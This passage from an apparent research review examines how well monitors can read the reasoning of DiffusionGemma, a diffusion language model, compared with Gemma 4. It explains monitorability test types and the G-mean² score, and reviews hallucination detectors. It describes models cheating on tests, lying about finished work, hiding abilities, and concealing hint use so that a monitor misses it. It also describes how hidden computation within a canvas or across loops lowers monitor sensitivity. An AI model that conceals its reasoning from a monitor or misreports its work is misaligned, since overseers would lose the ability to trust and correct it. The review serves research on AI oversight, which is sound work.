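The formula therefore describes attention-based networks well early in training, but gradually less well as training continues. Hunt and colleagues also explain why the patches shrink. The formula starts copying training images once a patch carries more than ln *N* nats of information about its source, where *N* is the number of training images (9.2 nats for 10,000 images). A patch reveals more about its source as the noise falls, so it must shrink to stay below this limit.

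*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to random-token noise, the kind DiffusionGemma uses. It compares patches by counting the positions where they differ. For a 32 × 32 image with two possible values per pixel, limiting the model to 3 × 3 patches reduces the number of patterns it has to distinguish from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 512. It's unclear how useful this would be for DiffusionGemma, whose attention covers the whole canvas.

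### What counts as success

An attention map looks successful if the highlighted area contains the named object, but that could happen even if the word had no effect there. A circuit has to meet the harder test of predicting what happens when someone changes it. The formula has to predict every pixel from the starting noise, including mistakes such as a third trouser leg.

The formula can predict an image without showing how the network computed it. The two rules for Catalan numbers gave the same list by different calculations, so a network could also match the formula's predictions without comparing patches. CIFAR10's 50,000 training images contain about 51 million patches, and the formula uses all of them at every step, whereas the network has only its weights.

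The formula can be used to identify the training patch behind each pixel, but that patch may not have been necessary to produce the image. According to *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), separately trained models often turn the same starting noise into nearly identical images, even when their training sets share no images. If someone removed the identified patch and retrained the network, a similar patch could probably take its place.

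The formula also explains little about how prompts affect images, because Kamb and Ganguli's networks received at most a category label, such as "shirt". It can't explain, for example, why a prompt for a white stop sign produces a red one. The DifFRACT graph identifies features that contribute to the error and help to correct it, but it explains one feature at one step and can't predict the rest of the picture.

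## Whether a monitor can use what it reads

Someone who has to check thousands of outputs a day can't trace a circuit for each one. A practical alternative is to have a second model, the monitor, check the first model's written reasoning for particular things, such as cheating on a test. Monitorability is how well the monitor can infer such things from that reasoning.

Monitorability, meaning whether a monitor can use what it reads, differs from both kinds of transparency. Suppose a prompt contains a leaked answer, B, and the model writes that it will choose B because the leaked file lists it. A monitor can correctly report that the leak influenced the answer without knowing how the network computed that answer. But if every snapshot of a DiffusionGemma run were readable and none mentioned the leak, the monitor would miss it. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) also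 distinguish monitorability from faithfulness, since reasoning can be useful evidence even if it doesn't accurately explain how the model reached its answer. They add that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model.

### Three kinds of test

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues published a set of monitorability tests that other researchers have since adopted. Engels and colleagues used the openly available part, which has twelve datasets of three types.

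Intervention tests change the prompt and check whether the monitor detects the effect. For example, the tester adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model then picks B more often, the monitor should detect from the model's reasoning that the hint influenced the answer.

Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. A physics question might require a certain theorem, and the monitor has to find where the model mentions or applies it.

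Outcome-property tests use tasks in which the output reveals something about the model's behaviour. For example, if no honest program could pass a set of checks and the model's program passes, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to find evidence of the cheating in the text it reads. The only open dataset of this type consists of questions about charts with the charts removed, and tests whether the model lies about having completed the task.

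All three resemble the question test for readable states, but the monitor normally gets the finished text instead of a state partway through.

### How the score works

The usual score is called G-mean². Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, set out its definition for intervention tests. The tester runs the same question many times with and without the hint, as in this invented example:

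| Runs | Number | Monitor reports that the hint mattered |
|---|---|---|
| With the hint, model gives the hinted answer | 80 | 48 |
| With the hint, model gives another answer | 20 | 2 |
| Without the hint | 100 | 10 |

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 20 of the 100 runs without the hint. The hint then raises the rate from 20% to 80%, so at least 60 of the 80 hinted answers, or 75%, must be due to it. The monitor reported the hint in 48 of the 80, or 60%. The score divides the second percentage by the first, because the monitor shouldn't have to flag answers that the model would have given anyway:

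sensitivity = min(1, 0.60 / 0.75) = 0.80

The monitor correctly stayed silent in 18 of the 20 runs in which the model ignored the hint, and in 90 of the 100 runs without one. Both rates are 0.90, and the score combines them with the sensitivity:

G-mean² = 0.80 × √(0.90 × 0.90) = 0.72

A monitor scores 0 if it flags everything or nothing. In the version that Xiong and colleagues used, the monitor is told that the model should explicitly mention the hint, so a model that follows the hint without mentioning it lowers the score.

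Fu and colleagues show that the sensitivity figure is an upper bound. In the example, all 48 reports could concern the 60 answers that the hint caused, for a sensitivity of 48/60, or 0.80. But 20 of the reports could concern answers that the model would have given anyway, which would reduce sensitivity to 28/60, or 0.47, and the score to 0.42. The choice of bound can change a conclusion. After one kind of training, a small Qwen model's score on logic questions rose by 12 points under the upper bound but fell by 6 under the lower one. These scores leave out the monitor's false alarms on runs without a hint. Guan and colleagues published equivalent bounds in October 2026.

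### DiffusionGemma against Gemma 4

Engels and colleagues ran both models on all twelve datasets and gave the monitor each model's full reasoning and answer. They could compare the models on only six:

| Type | Compared | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Hints on science and mathematics questions (DAFT and GPQA); a hint in cipher (GPQA); a user who thinks the author of a moral anecdote is in the wrong | Hints on competition mathematics; advice to users whose stored profiles mention demographic traits; a moral anecdote told as the user's own; a user who thinks the author is not in the wrong; a threat to delete the model if it shows dangerous knowledge |
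| Process | Theorems in competition mathematics; theorems in graduate-level physics | None |
| Outcome property | None | The missing chart |

The evaluation excludes the five intervention datasets because at least one of the models barely responded to the changed prompt, and a monitor has nothing to detect if a hint has no effect. It also excludes the chart dataset because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it.

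The two models scored similarly on the remaining six datasets, five of which consist of science or mathematics questions and only one of which concerns a moral judgement. The omitted tests include those closest to what a safety monitor would look for, such as a model hiding its abilities or lying about its work. It is good news that DiffusionGemma didn't lie about the chart, but this doesn't show whether a monitor would have caught a lie.

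DiffusionGemma's answers to these tests ran over many canvases, which it writes from left to right, so an argument that continues from one canvas to the next has to pass through text that the monitor can read. This may partly explain the similar scores, which are weak evidence about reasoning within a canvas.

DiffusionGemma also wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 on every dataset, which should have made it harder to monitor, since Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. Developers can't set how long either model reasons, so Engels and colleagues couldn't compare them at equal lengths. In such a comparison, DiffusionGemma might do better than Gemma 4.

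The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, an open-weight model, with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model of similar size, using that control. Both models took many of the same public tests at three reasoning settings each. At similar output lengths, they matched on the process tests and the tests with hints in cipher. On DAFT questions with a hint from an authority figure, Beam scored about 0.90 and GLM-5.3-Flash 0.5 to 0.6. At least some of these tests can therefore detect large differences between models, which makes the similar results for DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 more informative.

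The Beam team also guarded against bias in choosing questions. They collected 30 responses with and 30 without each hint, used 18 of each to select questions on which the hint had a reliable effect, and scored only the other 12 of each. If the same responses are used for both selection and scoring, the effect tends to look larger than it is on the selected questions. In the example above, if the rate without the hint were, by chance, 10% instead of 20%, the sensitivity would fall from 0.80 to 0.69 with no change in the monitor's reports.

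Similar scores don't show that two models are equally monitorable. If they scored 0.70 and 0.62, each with a margin of error of 0.10, the true difference could be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.22. To show that the models are equivalent, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference they could accept, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of diffusion from the effect of DiffusionGemma's extra training. Xiong and colleagues found that training data alone can change these scores. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks brought Qwen3-4B to a peak average of 0.54, and a further stage on instruction following raised the peak to 0.64. DiffusionGemma's training could have made its writing easier to monitor while diffusion made it harder, or the reverse. Running the tests on DiffusionGemma's weights in left-to-right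 mode would help separate the two effects.

### A test confined to one canvas

Engels and colleagues propose new tests in which the model has to reason in fewer than 256 tokens. Within one canvas, DiffusionGemma can use content that disappears before the final text, as it seemed to do with the digit 3 in the "Gold" sequence. A monitor that reads only the final text would miss that content. Future models may also have much larger canvases, which would let them fit a long argument in one canvas.

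Short reasoning is usually harder to monitor in any model, so a low score for DiffusionGemma wouldn't be enough to show that diffusion was the cause. Testers would also need to have Gemma 4 answer the same questions in equally short texts. If DiffusionGemma then scored clearly lower, they could show the monitor its intermediate steps as well. If the score recovered, that would mean the missing information was in the steps. Otherwise, the result would suggest that the monitor couldn't find the information in either the steps or the final text.

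Research on looped models suggests another condition to include. These models run the same layers several times before writing each token, which gives them more hidden computation without more parameters. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, found no evidence that they are systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. But the number of loops sometimes mattered when the researchers told models to conceal the hint. Raising it from 4 to 8 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking lowered the monitor's sensitivity from 78% to 42% on logic questions, from 41% to 24% on science and from 54% to 44% on engineering. Sensitivity stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks.

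These are small models from one family, and the score does not account for false alarms. Still, extra hidden computation may matter more when a model has a reason to hide something, and none of the six datasets used for DiffusionGemma includes instructions to conceal a hint.

### Showing the monitor the intermediate steps

Intermediate steps could also make a diffusion model easier to monitor than a left-to-right one. A monitor that saw the model's top guesses at each step could detect an answer that settled before any reasoning appeared, or a result that the model used and then removed. Engels and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it.

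The main drawback is the amount of text. For an average answer of 16 canvases with 12 steps each, the leading guesses alone come to about 49,000 tokens, and eight candidates per position would bring the total to about 393,000. A monitor would take longer to read all this and might overlook the few entries that matter.

Engels and colleagues suggest filtering out duplicates and words similar to the final ones. Removing duplicates seems safe if the record still shows when each guess changed. Removing similar words is riskier, because it could hide a change from one digit to another. A shorter record could list every change in the answer and only the largest changes elsewhere.

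### Detectors of factual errors

The best evidence that intermediate steps are useful comes from detectors of hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. Most of these detectors use numbers from the denoising record instead of words, and researchers have tested them on the masked models LLaDA and Dream.

*TRACEDET* (Chang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that signs of an error often emerge over many denoising steps, and it trains a detector to pick out the most informative steps. *DynHD* (2026) objects that selecting a few steps can miss the overall trend, so its detector uses how uncertainty changes through the run.

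Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, use a formula that needs no training. At each step they take the entropy of the tokens that the sampler is filling in, then give later steps more weight:

TRE = Σ (t/T) · (total entropy of the tokens filled at step t)

Here *T* is the number of steps, and a higher score means an error is more likely. If the totals in a four-step run are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, the score is 1.225. The same totals in reverse order give a score of 0.525.

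The table gives average AUROCs over three sets of questions, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Detector | What it uses | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Differences in meaning between several answers | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| EigenScore | Internal vectors from several answers | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| TraceDet | Uncertainty at selected steps, after training | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| TRE | Uncertainty about each token when the sampler fills it | 0.83 | 0.81 |

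The denoising record contains useful information about errors, but most of it may lie in one number per token, the entropy when the model fills that token in. On trivia questions, TRE had an AUROC of 0.82 with LLaDA. Weighting all steps equally lowered this only to 0.81, but using the entropy of every position, not just those being filled, lowered it to 0.64. A left-to-right model also has an entropy for each token when it writes it, so these results don't show that watching a text develop adds much. TRE also sums entropies, so longer answers tend to score higher, and a detector based on length alone would be a useful comparison.

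In *DeMTS*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for using the whole record. They noticed that in some wrong answers, some tokens stay uncertain late in the run while others become confident, and that one unstable token can disturb related ones. Their detector uses the entropy of every position at every step, and they report that it outperforms existing methods. It also uses the network's internal vectors, which may account for some of the improvement.

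These detectors estimate whether an answer is wrong, not why the model gave it, so none of them can replace a monitor that reads the reasoning. For example, a model that copied a leaked answer could be confident at every step.

### Confidence when DiffusionGemma accepts a token

DiffusionGemma gives a similar signal in the entropy of its tokens at first acceptance, which predicted correct answers in mathematics but not in factual recall. The fuller results from Asaria and colleagues show how firm each finding is:

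| | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.749 | 0.471 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.602 to 0.879 | 0.383 to 0.544 |
| Correct, third of runs with the lowest entropy | 100% | 88% |
| Correct, middle third | 67% | 94% |
| Correct, third with the highest entropy | 62% | 91% |
| Wrong answers in 100 runs | 24 | 9 |

A monitor could use this to decide which mathematics answers to check first. But the evidence is limited, because each task had only 20 prompts, run five times. The 24 mathematical errors could come from as few as five prompts, and the nine factual errors from as few as two.

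The factual result seems to conflict with TRE, which worked well on trivia questions. The questions and models differed, but the samplers may explain much of the conflict. The masked models filled their answers in a fixed number of steps, so they sometimes had to fill a position while their predictions were still uncertain. In wrong answers, the total entropy of the newly filled tokens rose to about 2 or 3 near the end. DiffusionGemma's sampler can keep rejecting an uncertain name until the model settles on one. By then the entropy is low whether the name is right or wrong, and accepted tokens averaged at most 0.012 nats.

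If this explanation is right, the useful signal in DiffusionGemma would come before acceptance. Researchers could test this by measuring how long each name or date stayed uncertain, or how many candidates it went through, and checking whether that predicts factual errors better than the entropy at acceptance.
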